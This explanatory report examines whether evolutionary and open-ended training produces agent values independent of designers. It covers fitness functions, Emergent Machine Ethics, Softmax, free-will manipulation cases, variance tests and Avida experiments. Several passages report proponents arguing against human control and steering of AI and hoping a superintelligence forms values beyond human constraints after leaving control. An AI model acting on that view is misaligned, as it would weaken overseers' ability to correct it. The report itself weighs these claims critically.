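# Whether open-ended and evolutionary training frees an agent's values from its designers' choices

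## How evolutionary and open-ended training work, and what is claimed for them

Evolutionary training is a family of methods, based on biological evolution, for producing computer programs, robots and artificial agents. The designer starts with a population of agents, lets some leave more copies than others, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. Engineers have used these methods since the 1960s, for example to find shapes for nozzles and antennas, and the results often surprise them because they did not design the shapes themselves.

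Some researchers extend this observation to values. They hold that agents evolving in a rich enough world, with no fixed goal, would develop values that do not derive from their makers' preferences. Whether this is true depends on how such training works, especially how much a person has to decide before the first agent runs.

In this report, a *value* is an agent's lasting disposition to seek or avoid some kind of outcome. An observer can identify it from the agent's behaviour or, if the agent learns from an internal reward signal, from that signal. The term is neutral, so a disposition to hoard food counts as a value just as a disposition to keep promises does. The *designer* is whoever sets up the training process, including its world, rules, starting material and stopping point. A *design choice* is any setting of that process that could have been different, such as the size of the world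 or the number of generations, whether or not the designer thought of it as a choice about values.

### One generation, step by step

Take a population of 100 simulated creatures, each under the control of a small neural network. The strengths of the network's connections, a list of numbers, determine what the creature does, and this list serves as its genome. One generation then runs as follows:

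1. *Life.* Each creature acts in the world for a set time, or until it dies.
2. *Selection.* Some creatures leave many copies, some leave few, and some leave none.
3. *Inheritance.* Each offspring receives its parent's list of numbers, or a mixture of two parents' lists.
4. *Variation.* The program changes a few of the inherited numbers at random. Most of these mutations do harm or nothing, and a few help.

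If creatures of a new variant leave *a* copies each on average, all others leave *b*, and the variant makes up a share *p* of the population, then its share in the next generation is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The ratio of the variant to the rest of the population therefore grows by the factor *a*/*b* in each generation. A variant that starts at 1% of the population and leaves 10% more copies than its rivals reaches one half after about 49 generations and 99% after about 97. In small populations, a useful variant can die out early by chance, and a harmful one can take over. For this reason, two *runs* (executions of the same training process with different sets of random numbers) can end with different agents.

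The formula contains only numbers of copies, with no term for why a variant leaves more of them. A creature that seeks sweet tastes will spread where sweet things are nourishing, although it has no interest in offspring. Its desire for sweetness is a *proxy drive*: a desire for something other than reproduction that an agent has because it helped its ancestors reproduce.

### Written rewards, explicit fitness and implicit fitness

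Developers more often train agents by reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. The agent tries actions, and a learning algorithm adjusts its network so that those that led to high reward become more likely. If *θ* stands for the network's numbers and *J*(*θ*) for the total reward the agent can expect, many algorithms repeat the step *θ* ← *θ* + *α*∇*J*(*θ*), which moves the numbers in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, with *α* kept small to limit the size of each step. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a second model that developers trained to predict which answers people prefer. In both cases, a single agent changes during training, and each change follows from a standard that people supplied.

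Evolution requires only that some agents be copied more than others, not a direction of improvement. That difference can arise in two ways. One is *explicit fitness*, a score written by the designer that decides which agents reproduce. A designer who wants a walking creature might measure how far each one gets in thirty seconds and copy the best ten. This is closer to reinforcement learning than the word "evolution" suggests, since the score still encodes what the designer wants and only the search method differs.

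*Implicit fitness* is the rate at which agents leave copies under the rules of their world, without an explicit score. For example, creatures on a grid might lose one unit of energy with each step, gain energy from plants, split in two when they reach 100 units and vanish at zero. The program never ranks them, but good foragers become common because they split more often. Someone still chose the 100 units, the energy cost of a step and the speed at which plants grow back. The claim about values is most appealing here because critics can't point to a formula where the designer's preferences entered.

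Designers can also combine evolution with learning. An agent may inherit an internal reward signal and learn from it during its life, while evolution changes the signal across generations. The designer then writes neither the behaviour nor the reward that the agent learns from.

### Open-ended training, curricula and artificial life

Most training ends when the agent reaches the target score or stops improving, and the designer switches the process off. *Open-ended training* keeps producing new challenges or behaviours instead of ending at a fixed goal. One way to get this is to make agents a large part of each other's surroundings. When prey become faster, for example, predators have to adapt, which creates a new problem for the prey. Another way is to have a program generate new mazes as agents master the old ones. The program then chooses the *curriculum*, which is the order and selection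 of tasks or worlds that an agent meets during training. A designer can also write a curriculum by hand, with easy mazes before hard ones.

Much of the work on open-ended evolution comes from *artificial life*, the study of lifelike processes, such as reproduction and evolution, in software, robots or chemistry. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986 and organised its first conference a year later. Its best-known early systems, Tierra (1991) and Avida (1993), contain digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves with mutations. Open-ended evolution became one of the field's central aims, but it has proved hard to achieve because artificial worlds tend to stop producing anything fundamentally new. Researchers also disagree on how to define and measure it.

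One run in one world is weak evidence about where values come from, because a value found there may be due to that world's settings. A stronger test is whether the value shows *invariance across designs*, meaning that it appears under every design in a stated range.

### Why some researchers want values to evolve

The hope for evolved machine morality is older than present-day AI. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), J. Storrs Hall warned against giving robots special instructions to treat humans well. He expected machines cleverer than their makers to find loopholes in any such instruction or reprogram themselves to remove it. He thought they would need a general ethics as valuable to them as to people.

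Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo and several colleagues have since developed a related idea into a research programme called Emergent Machine Ethics. In the paper *Emergent Machine Ethics*, written with Rafal Rzepka and Ryutaro Ichise, Yamakawa and Endo (2025) give three reasons to doubt that people can keep advanced AI under control by fixing its values beforehand. Human supervisors cannot judge the work of systems far more capable than they are. Human values change, so values fixed today will fit badly later. And when many AI agents interact, the group may behave in ways that nobody can manage by supervising its members. The four authors prefer a "co-creative ethics", made up of norms that favour living together and that humans, AIs and mixtures of the two form by interacting.

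The San Francisco company Softmax has reached a similar position. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, started it with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, contrasts "organic" alignment, in which individuals come to share a goal, with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI follows somebody's rules or intentions. A hierarchy works until the rules or the person at the top are wrong, which becomes more likely as the subordinate gets cleverer, so it is most reliable while the AI is weak and the need for it is smallest. Shear puts it more harshly. He considers the paradigm of "control and steering" fatally flawed, according to the summary of a November 2025 podcast, a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*.

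These are serious objections to fixed values and permanent control, but they do not yet support evolved values. A process that nobody steers can also arrive at a bad rule, and then no one can correct it. The proponents need to explain why evolution or social learning would lead to good values.

### How good values might arise

Hall compared human moral codes to grammars, because people are born ready to learn one and the codes of different cultures vary within limits that the brain sets. He saw a code as a set of rules that spread because societies prospered when their members obeyed it against their own interest and common sense. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. A group with a working rule against cheating grows, conquers its neighbours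 or attracts imitators. The rules may start out random. This is implicit fitness applied to cultures, and Hall saw no reason why it should apply only to humans. He thought the world had room for nearly autonomous machines with a moral sense, so machines with consciences would probably appear and thrive eventually.

*The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of Hall's later book *Beyond AI*, adds a mechanism based on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and a simple cooperative strategy, tit-for-tat, came out ahead. Hall argued that where agents can recognise one another, cooperators can prosper and cooperation can become an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everybody follows it. Formally, where *E*(*S*, *T*) is the payoff to an agent playing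 *S* against one playing *T*, *S* is stable if, for every other strategy *T*, either *E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*), or the two are equal and *E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*).

Yamakawa and Endo rely on the same concept. The core of their programme, Ethics Emergence Dynamics, would use game theory and simulations with many learning agents to find the conditions under which a co-creative ethics is stable in this sense. The answer could go either way, because stability depends entirely on the payoffs *E*, which in a simulated world follow from the rules of that world. Stability also does not require kindness. When two agents play the prisoner's dilemma only once, universal cheating is stable and universal cooperation is not.

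Hall acknowledged this dependence on circumstances. He wrote that AIs in the same environment as humans would evolve a similar morality, but that their environment will differ. Some AIs may be so much more capable than others that they no longer benefit from returning favours. Companies will build selfish AIs, and armies will build AIs with motives that he found just as disturbing. He also saw several offsetting advantages. An AI with no natural lifespan cannot count on dying before somebody discovers its crimes. It could prove that it will keep a promise by opening its program to inspection. Trade also benefits both partners even when they are very unequal. In Hall's example, one worker makes eight widgets or four "doohickeys" in an hour, and a neighbour makes one of either. If the neighbour trades eight doohickeys for twelve widgets, the fast worker saves half an hour and the slow one saves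 four hours.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares trade only with having no dealings. A much stronger party might gain more by taking the neighbour's workshop. Hall's case rests on human history and on Axelrod's tournaments, whose entrants were short strategies that people had written, and not on observations of machines that evolved a conscience.

Softmax bases its approach on the living body. Muscle cells and liver cells have different day-to-day goals but share a deeper one, the organism's flourishing, and the company sees the same pattern in packs, families and nations. It plans to train agents together in simple game-like worlds until small groups of them align. Each group would then count as one larger agent and train with other such groups, and so on up to a scale at which humans could join. The training is open-ended because every agent has to learn its role from others that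 are still learning, so the problem keeps changing.

Unlike the cells of one body, however, separately trained agents have no shared interest unless the rules of their environment create one. The cells carry almost identical genomes, and nearly all of them can pass those genomes on only through the body's reproductive cells, so their evolutionary interests largely coincide before any of them has learned anything. Cancer shows how a line of cells can harm the body by multiplying independently of the body's needs.

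### How much the proponents leave to the process

*Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics* (Yamakawa and Hayashi, 2024), a forerunner of Emergent Machine Ethics, has the boldest wording. Yamakawa and Hayashi asked whether a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might develop altruism towards life on Earth after leaving human control. They wrote that present methods impose human intentions and values, and that they were interested in an AI "autonomously forming ethical values beyond these constraints". They still proposed that people encourage this outcome through what they called ethics induction.

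A year later, *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) presented this hope as the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, which holds that under certain conditions advanced AI may converge on benevolent values. Yamakawa adopted the hypothesis on the ground that human efforts would be futile if such convergence were impossible. This is a reason to act as if the hypothesis might be true, but it isn't evidence for it. He didn't rely on the hypothesis alone, and also called for conventional alignment and several layers of monitoring.

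Yamakawa and Endo are just as careful in their December 2025 paper. They call convergence on a co-creative ethics a hope, say that nothing guarantees it, and describe their framework as a theory that has yet to be tested in large-scale experiments. They also give people a large role at the start. One of their three lines of work, Human Co-creation Groundwork, begins with "value injection", which uses familiar methods: imitation learning, in which an AI copies what people do; inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates from people's behaviour what they are trying to achieve; and extensions of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. Another line would have AIs and humans assess each other's conduct. Yamakawa and Endo also want to use well-designed limits on computing power and communication to guide agents towards cooperation.

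They say this differs from ordinary alignment in its purpose. The injected values are a starting point from which ethics should develop, and nobody is meant to fix them permanently. So they mean independence from continuing control, which still allows a great deal of human influence on where the process starts and which way it tends.

Their wider community takes a similar view. *AAAI Machine Ethics Workshop First CFP* (Slavkovik, 2025) invited papers on "value alignment through internal emergence rather than external control" and on cooperation without outside enforcement, for a workshop at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It also invited work on the older approach of specifying and verifying ethical behaviour, in which people write the rules and check that a machine obeys them. The workshop, held in Singapore in January 2026, accepted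 11 of 23 submissions. The organisers' *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* presents the two approaches as complementary. It also describes a planned comparison of earthly and AI "life-forms", on the assumption that both obey common principles, such as self-preservation, but develop different ways of regulating behaviour because they live under different constraints. If that is right, whoever sets an AI's constraints influences the ethics it develops.

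*Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* (Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues) summarises an invited talk by Elizaveta Tennant of University College London. She argued that learning alone is not enough to make an AI moral, since the AI may imitate moral behaviour without understanding what is at stake, and proposed combining learning with formal constraints.

Hall thought that, if his theory was right, machines would eventually evolve consciences on their own, but only after many societies of AIs had perished because their early ethics let them waste their strength on fighting. "Personally I don't want to wait," he wrote, and he recommended that people build consciences in. In the later chapter, he looked for traits that a self-improving AI would have no reason to discard, including trustworthiness that others can verify and a knowledge of economics, and advised builders to start with those.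 He also noted that evolution will act on AIs whether or not anyone plans it, if only because people buy more copies of the useful ones. This kind of fitness is implicit and consists largely of human preferences.

Softmax's experiments bring back a written score. In its game Cogs vs Clips, teams of agents have to develop shared conventions, and Softmax gives each team a collective score to make cooperation essential. The company's home page in mid-2026, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, advertises competitive leagues with rankings and "verified reward". An earlier project of Bloomin's used reward sharing, in which an agent receives part of what others earn. In *Metta Learning*, a talk on that project, Bloomin traced the idea to kin selection, the biological theory that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the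 cost to the helper. Reward sharing reproduces this inequality, because an agent that receives a fraction *s* of its partner's reward gains by helping whenever *sb* > *c*. The agents may discover for themselves how to help each other, but in the simplest version of the scheme the designer sets *s*.

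## What "free of the designer's values" can mean

The argument for evolved values has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody writes the agents' values down.
2. Selection in the world produces those values.
3. Building a world is not choosing values.
4. Therefore, the values are free of the designer's.

Most proponents are more cautious than this. Yamakawa and Endo, for instance, would inject human values at the start. But this reasoning is what makes implicit fitness attractive, and its conclusion doesn't follow from its three premises. All three could be true of a world whose settings still determine what its agents come to want. The conclusion follows only if we assume that designers affect values only by writing or choosing them, or if we define "free" narrowly.

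### What evidence bears on each premise

One can check whether anybody wrote the values down by searching the program for a score, a reward or a list of goals, and then examining the starting agents. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated society of large language model agents, has no pre-specified objectives, but its agents start with whatever their models learned from human text, so searching the simulation's code is not enough.

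Testing whether selection produced a value, such as aggression, requires a comparison population in which the program picks parents at random. If those agents become just as aggressive, something other than selection is the cause, perhaps the starting agents or what they learn during life. The rewards can also change during a run, as they do in the algorithm tested in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), but somebody still has to write the rule that changes them.

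The claim that building a world is not choosing values mixes a question about the effects of design choices with one about the designers' purposes. Experiments that vary the world address the effects. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), for example, used no explicit objectives but varied the resource rules, the creatures' range of vision and the strength of their attacks to see how much behaviour changed. The best evidence of purposes is what designers say they are trying to produce. *JaxLife* (2024), which describes a simulator for evolving agents, explains that no computer can simulate the whole Earth, so builders must leave most of it out, and to decide what to keep they must first say which behaviour they would like to emerge. It names advanced reasoning as one aim.

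### Five senses of "free"

Suppose a designer makes plants grow slowly, only to save computing time. Food runs short, creatures that drive rivals away from it leave more copies, and the population becomes aggressive. Whether this aggression is free of the designer's values depends on which of five things "free" means:

- *Unspecified*: no rule, score or example in the training process states the value.
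- *Unforeseen*: the designer did not expect the value before the run.
- *Different from what the designer wants*: the designer would have preferred agents without it.
- *Independent of the designer's choices*: the value appears equally often and equally strongly under every design in a stated range.
- *The agent's own*: the value belongs to the agent in some stronger sense than being present in it.

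The designer did not specify or foresee the aggression, and does not want it. It still depends on the designer's choices, because it would not have arisen if the designer had made plants grow faster.

Whether a value is unforeseen depends on what the designer knows. An ecologist might have predicted the fighting, and anyone can predict it after watching one run. Whether the value differs from what the designer wanted is a separate question. A designer who hopes for gentle agents may get them in a world where every available setting would have produced gentleness. Those agents are as the designer wished, but not because of any choice the designer made. So whether agents' values match the designer's wishes doesn't settle whether those values are independent of the designer's choices.

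The hardest thing to define is what makes a value the agent's own. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, ties this to staying alive. He argues that values began with organisms that must constantly rebuild themselves or die, so that some things are good or bad for them. Natural selection then gave them internal signals of what helps or harms their survival, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. On this account, language models have no goals of their own, because their goals come from users' prompts. Masumori (2026), in *OpenLife*, similarly distinguishes today's AI agents, which pursue tasks that people define, from an autonomous agent, which would generate norms from what it needs to keep existing. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers methods in which agents reward themselves for learning progress or discover goals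 from experience. It counts these as steps toward such autonomy, but finds that full autonomy has not been achieved.

A simulated creature that vanishes when its energy runs out meets part of this standard, because it has to eat to persist. It does not build or repair its own parts, though. The designer also wrote the rule that makes it vanish, but a value can belong to an agent even when someone else's choices explain why the agent has it. Animals, for example, did not choose the chemistry that makes them starve, and we still say their hunger is their own.

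Another account ties ownership of a value to reflection. Philosophers of moral responsibility often ask whether an agent acquired a value through its own capacities or in a way that bypassed them. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* includes the capacity to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values among these. A creature with a few dozen neurons has no such capacity, so by this standard its aggression doesn't belong to it or to anyone else.

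### Influence without preference

The slow-growing plants also show why we need to distinguish influence from preference. Let *W* be what the designer wants the agents to value, *D* the design, and *V* what the agents end up valuing. A designer's preferences can affect the agents' values through the design (*W* → *D* → *V*). A design choice *influences* the agents' values if changing it would change *V*. Such a choice also *expresses* the designer's values if the designer made it to get that result and would have chosen differently had they wanted something else.

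In the plant example, only the link from *D* to *V* exists. The designer was thinking about computing time and would have picked the same growth rate whatever they thought of aggression. The reverse can happen if a designer who hopes to produce kindness adds a communication channel that the creatures never use. The designer's preference then affects the design but not the creatures' values.

The conclusion that evolved values are "free of the designer's" is ambiguous. It can mean that the values do not express what the designer wants, which a careless designer may achieve easily. It can also mean that the values do not depend on what the designer did. Carelessness does not achieve this, because an arbitrary setting can shape values as strongly as a deliberate one, and with an arbitrary setting nobody will have checked whether the resulting values are good. The first sense may be enough for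 people who worry that designers will impose their own morality, but people who hope that evolution will find good values whoever runs it need the second.

### A test for independence

Independence is the only sense that researchers can measure directly. Let *V* now be a number, such as the share of encounters in which a creature attacks, and let *s* be the random numbers used in a run. The design *D* and the random numbers together determine *V*, so *V* = *f*(*D*, *s*). Statisticians treat other simulations with built-in chance the same way. For example, *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes adding a "seed variable" to the ordinary inputs.

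Write E[*V*|*D*] for the average of *V* over many runs of one design. The total variance then splits into two parts:

Var(*V*) = Var(E[*V*|*D*]) + E[Var(*V*|*D*)]

The first part measures how far the averages of different designs lie from each other, and the second how much runs of the same design differ. The share of the variance due to design is

Var(E[*V*|*D*]) / Var(*V*).

In an invented example, there are two worlds, each with two equally likely outcomes. The aggression rate ends at 0.1 or 0.2 in world A and at 0.7 or 0.8 in world B. The averages are 0.15 and 0.75, and the overall average is 0.45. Each world's average lies 0.3 from the overall average, so the variance between worlds is 0.3² = 0.09. Each outcome lies 0.05 from its own world's average, so the variance within worlds is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance is 0.0925, and the share due to design is 0.09 / 0.0925, or about 97%.

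If world B is instead a near copy of world A, with slightly faster plant growth and rates of 0.12 and 0.22, the averages differ by only 0.02, the variance between worlds is 0.0001, and the share drops to about 4%. Both shares are correct. They differ because the worlds in the first comparison were much less alike, so a claim that a value is independent of design is incomplete without the range of worlds it covers.

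In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the biologist Richard Lewontin made this objection to attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. The result depends on which genes and environments are common in the population. Even if genes account for all the variation in a trait today, a simple change in the environment could still alter the trait completely. The same holds for designs. If 99 of every 100 runs took place in world A and one in world B, the share due to design would fall from 97% to about 59%, although neither world had changed.

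Lewontin also warned against reading such shares as measures of how much each cause contributed. If one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall's volume is due to each. Likewise, the 97% describes the differences between runs. It does not mean that the designer supplied 97% of the creatures' aggression.

A share of zero can also be misleading. Suppose world A always produces a rate of 0.5, while in world B the rate is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, so the share is zero, even though world A reliably produces moderate creatures and world B produces either pacifists or killers. Full independence requires the whole distribution of *V*, not just its average, to be the same under every design. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (2020) describes an alternative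 that would detect the difference by holding the random numbers fixed and varying only the inputs. In this example, design would then account for all of the variance. If every run of every design gives the same rate, the total variance is zero and the share is undefined, although this is the clearest possible case of invariance across designs.

Researchers also need many runs. If they did only two runs in each of two identical worlds, with normally distributed noise, and applied the formula directly to the results, they would on average attribute a third of the variance to design by chance.

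They also have to measure chance correctly, by comparing runs that share the same settings. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) reports 3,250 runs of an ecological simulation, five for each combination of settings, and finds that the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, explained a negligible part of the variance. This means that no seed pushed the results in a consistent direction across all settings, but chance could still have mattered, because a seed that raises the outcome under one setting can lower it under another.

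Experiments on evolution have used a related method for decades. Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, used Avida to study how much a population's past constrains its evolution. They let ten populations evolve from one ancestor in a world where organisms grew faster if they could perform any of 38 logic functions. From each population they took the most common organism at an early, a middle and a late stage. Each of these 30 founders then started ten new populations in each of two new worlds, 600 in all. One world rewarded 38 new functions as well as the old ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

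Bundy and his co-authors separated three contributions: adaptation, the general change from founders to descendants; chance, the differences among populations with the same founder; and history, the differences among groups with different founders. For populations with the longest past, history affected final fitness as much as adaptation did in the world that kept the old functions, but adaptation far outweighed history in the world with only new functions. Genome length, on which selection acted weakly, depended mostly on history and chance in both worlds.

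They measured fitness and genome length, not values directly, but the experiment suggests that a value with little effect on reproduction would owe more to the starting agents and to accidents than to selection. The premise that selection produces such a value would then be false. The starting agents are also part of the design, so a fair test has to vary them along with the world. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) describes an experiment that did this with *E. coli*. Each of 16 founding strains evolved in four environments, with three repetitions in each, for a total of 192 populations. Because every strain evolved in every environment, the researchers could separate the effects of strain and environment.

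### Four hard cases

The five senses give different verdicts on cases where somebody clearly had a hand in an agent's values:

| Value | Unspecified? | Unforeseen? | Different from what the designer wants? | Independent of the designer's choices? | The agent's own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sheepdog's urge to herd | Yes | No | No | No | Plausibly |
| A goal that a designer draws by lottery | No | Yes | Usually | Only if the list of goals is fixed | No |
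| A value that an AI reaches by revising its first ones | Yes | Often | Possibly | Unknown | Yes, if reflection is the standard |
| The values of a man whom a goddess creates to carry out her plan | Yes | No | No | No | Disputed |

Shepherds gave dogs a desire to herd by letting the best herders breed, without writing that desire into their genes directly. The desire reflects what shepherds wanted, even though a collie herds eagerly and seems to enjoy it. A defender of evolved values can reply that breeders pick the parents by hand, whereas the builder of a world does not. But if a shepherd built an estate where only dogs that keep sheep together could find food, and then left, after enough generations the estate would contain much the same dogs. A designer who knows which world to build can therefore express a preference through implicit fitness as faithfully as through breeding.

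Suppose a designer writes a thousand goals on slips of paper, draws one at random and programs it into an agent. The designer could not predict which goal would be drawn and may dislike it. Once the list is fixed, the random numbers *s* determine which goal is drawn, and the designer could change the odds only by changing the list. But a goal chosen at random is no more the agent's own than one the designer chose deliberately.

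A case from the literature on free will supports this. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe Natalie, a kind woman whose character changes overnight because of an electromagnetic storm. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, thinks it over and does so. No one manipulated her, so manipulation cannot be the reason to doubt that she is responsible. Xiaofei Liu has argued that such cases favour theories that locate the problem in the manipulator. De Marco disagrees, and holds that they give no reason to abandon the view that responsibility depends on whether the change bypassed the person's own capacities. On that view, removing the designer's preferences from the process does nothing to make a value the agent's own.

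The researcher Michele Campolo has proposed a "free agent", a kind of AI that would develop its own understanding of good and bad. It learns a model of the world, assigns a number to each possible state, and tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the first set of numbers. The agent also learns to reason by trying out "mental actions", which change the contents of a private workspace. From time to time it uses this reasoning to revise the numbers, so it may come to value something its designer never had in mind. Campolo means free in thought, so the agent could still be confined to answering yes or no.

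How much of the designer's first choice survives depends on how the agent revises it. Suppose each revision moves a number *v* one tenth of the way towards a figure *c* that the agent reaches by reasoning, so that the new *v* is 0.9*v* + 0.1*c*. If *c* stays the same, less than 1% of the starting value's influence remains after 44 revisions. Any influence the designer still has on *v* then comes almost entirely through whatever determines *c*, including the world in which the agent learned to reason. If instead the agent accepts only revisions that look good by its present numbers, the designer's numbers may persist indefinitely. Campolo expects some convergence from different starting points but doesn't know how much, and leaves the question to experiments. He also accepts that in a very simple world, where reasoning brings no advantage, the agent might never learn to reason and would keep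 the designer's numbers.

The proposal is most convincing when it explains how a value could become the agent's own through learning and reflection rather than evolution. Independence from the designer's values is a separate matter, which the variance test could measure if researchers varied the starting numbers, the revision rule and the world.

In the philosopher Alfred Mele's zygote case, a goddess named Diana lives in a universe where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she uses her knowledge of the laws and the state of the world to assemble a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Diana never interferes again, and Ernie deliberates like anyone else.

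Mele's case belongs to a debate about responsibility. The argument built on it is that Ernie is not responsible for the act and does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary people in such a universe, so they are not responsible either. De Marco and Cyr divide the replies into "hard-line" ones, which accept that Ernie is responsible, and "soft-line" ones, which look for a difference between him and ordinary people. A soft-line reply cannot rest on Diana bypassing his capacities, because she finished her work before he had any, but it can appeal to her intention. John Martin Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, answered that the distant intentions of those who bring a person into being are irrelevant to that person's responsibility. Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, asks why, if Diana really gave Ernie free will, she isn't nervous about how he will use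 it, and takes her calm as a sign that he could not act otherwise. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, found that ordinary people's intuitions do not settle the matter in the argument's favour.

For evolved agents, part of the case does not depend on who wins this debate. Even if Ernie is fully responsible and his values are his own, they are the ones that Diana's plan required. Human designers lack her foresight, but a simulation gives the same result every time it runs with the same random seed, so they can try many seeds and release only the agents they like. If each run has a 1 in 200 chance of producing the value they want, 1,000 runs have a more than 99% chance of producing it at least once. The designers have then chosen the value, even though selection inside the simulated world produced it and nobody wrote it down.

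## Fitness criteria: written scores and bare survival

A designer who wants to keep personal preferences out of evolution might start by deleting the score that determines which agents reproduce. Some researchers have made the score less detailed, and others have removed it. In both cases, the designer still has to decide how agents survive and reproduce.

### From detailed scores to bare results

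Evolutionary robotics applies artificial evolution to the control programs of robots, and sometimes to their bodies. Its fitness functions are usually explicit. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2009), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, sorted these functions into seven classes by how much the designer has to know about the solution beforehand:

| Class | How it works | Prior knowledge |
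|---|---|---|
| Training data | Robots score by reproducing the correct responses in a set of examples | Very high |
| Behavioural | The score rewards particular actions, such as turning when the front sensors detect something close | High |
| Functional incremental | The score rewards a simple ability first and harder ones later | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | The score combines rewards for results with rewards for particular actions or partial success | Moderate |
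| Environmental incremental | The score stays the same while the surroundings become harder | Moderate |
| Competitive | A robot's score depends on how it does against other robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | The score measures only success at the task | Very low |

Suppose a robot has to reach a lamp. An aggregate fitness function gives it credit only for arriving. A tailored function might add points for facing the lamp or for ending up near it, but both additions build in assumptions about the route. If walls block the direct path, the robot may have to turn away from the lamp to reach it.

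Aggregate functions leave the most room for solutions that nobody thought of, but they often fail at the start. If the task is to carry objects to a nest, robots with random control programs will almost never deliver one. They all score zero, so selection can't favor any robot over the others.

Nelson and colleagues describe an experiment that avoided this problem by changing the robot's starting conditions. A simulated robot had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside an arena, and its score was the time left when it finished. For the first 100 generations, each robot started with the peg already in its gripper. For the next 400, the peg lay directly in front of it, and for the last 100, the robot started from a random position. The starting conditions, unlike the scoring formula, hinted at a solution, since the experimenters had to know how to do the task before they could divide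 it into stages.

So the seven classes show how much a designer specifies about the method, but not how closely the score matches what the designer wants. A score that counts objects in the nest specifies almost nothing about method, yet it matches what the designer wants more closely than a reward for turning or grasping would.

In *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000), Floreano and Urzelai proposed another way to compare fitness functions, which Floreano also set out in a textbook with Stefano Nolfi. They used three dimensions: whether the function measures the robot's inner workings or its behaviour, whether the robot could take the measurements itself, and how many constraints a person imposes when selecting parents. The third dimension runs from explicit to implicit, and roughly, the more terms a function has, the more explicit it is. A function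 with separate rewards for gathering food, avoiding predators and recognising one's own kind is near the explicit end. A system in which creatures reproduce whenever their energy reaches a threshold is near the implicit end.

Floreano and Urzelai tried to keep constraints low in their own experiment. A small wheeled robot could switch on a lamp at one end of an arena by driving over a black patch at the other. It earned a point for each tenth of a second it spent on the grey floor under the lamp while the lamp was lit. It got nothing for avoiding walls, finding the switch or following the light, but it had to complete the whole sequence to score at all. The function's single term fully determines what the robot has to achieve. In the same way, a designer who wanted ruthless agents could score them only on the number of rivals they destroyed.

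Less explicit fitness functions give designers less control. Floreano and Urzelai imagined a legged robot whose score rewards only running its motors and keeping its belly off the floor. It might dance on the spot instead of walking. Even if the designer wanted it to walk, the dancing would still follow from the two things the designer chose to reward.

### Avida: rewards for logic functions

Avida falls between systems with a written score and systems with none. Researchers don't rank its digital organisms, but they set rewards that affect how fast the organisms run. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution can produce an ability that needs many parts working together.

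Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself. Fifteen instructions did the copying, and the other 35 were blanks. Copying errors changed, added or deleted instructions. When an organism divided, the program placed the offspring at random in one of the eight neighbouring cells or in the parent's own cell, and any organism already there died. Each run lasted the equivalent of about 15,900 generations of the ancestor.

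Organisms needed energy to execute their instructions. Each received an amount proportional to the length of its genome, multiplied by its rewards for performing logic functions on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, was a logic operation. It returns 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. Organisms had to build every other function from it.

Performing a function multiplied an organism's energy by 2*ⁿ*, where *n* is the smallest number of nand operations that can produce the function. The two easiest functions need one operation, so each doubled the energy. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), returns 1 wherever two strings agree. It needs five operations, so it multiplied the energy by 32. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism with all eight simpler functions received 2²⁰ times as much energy as one of the same length with none. Adding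 EQU raised the multiple to 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

Lenski and colleagues then changed the list of functions that earned energy:

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers 36 different lists with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every list, so no single simpler function, and no pair of them, was essential. Chance could easily explain the drop from 46% to 34%, but not the drop to zero. The populations rewarded only for EQU went through more genomes on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million, but they lacked simpler functions to build on. Those functions earned no reward, so selection did not preserve them.

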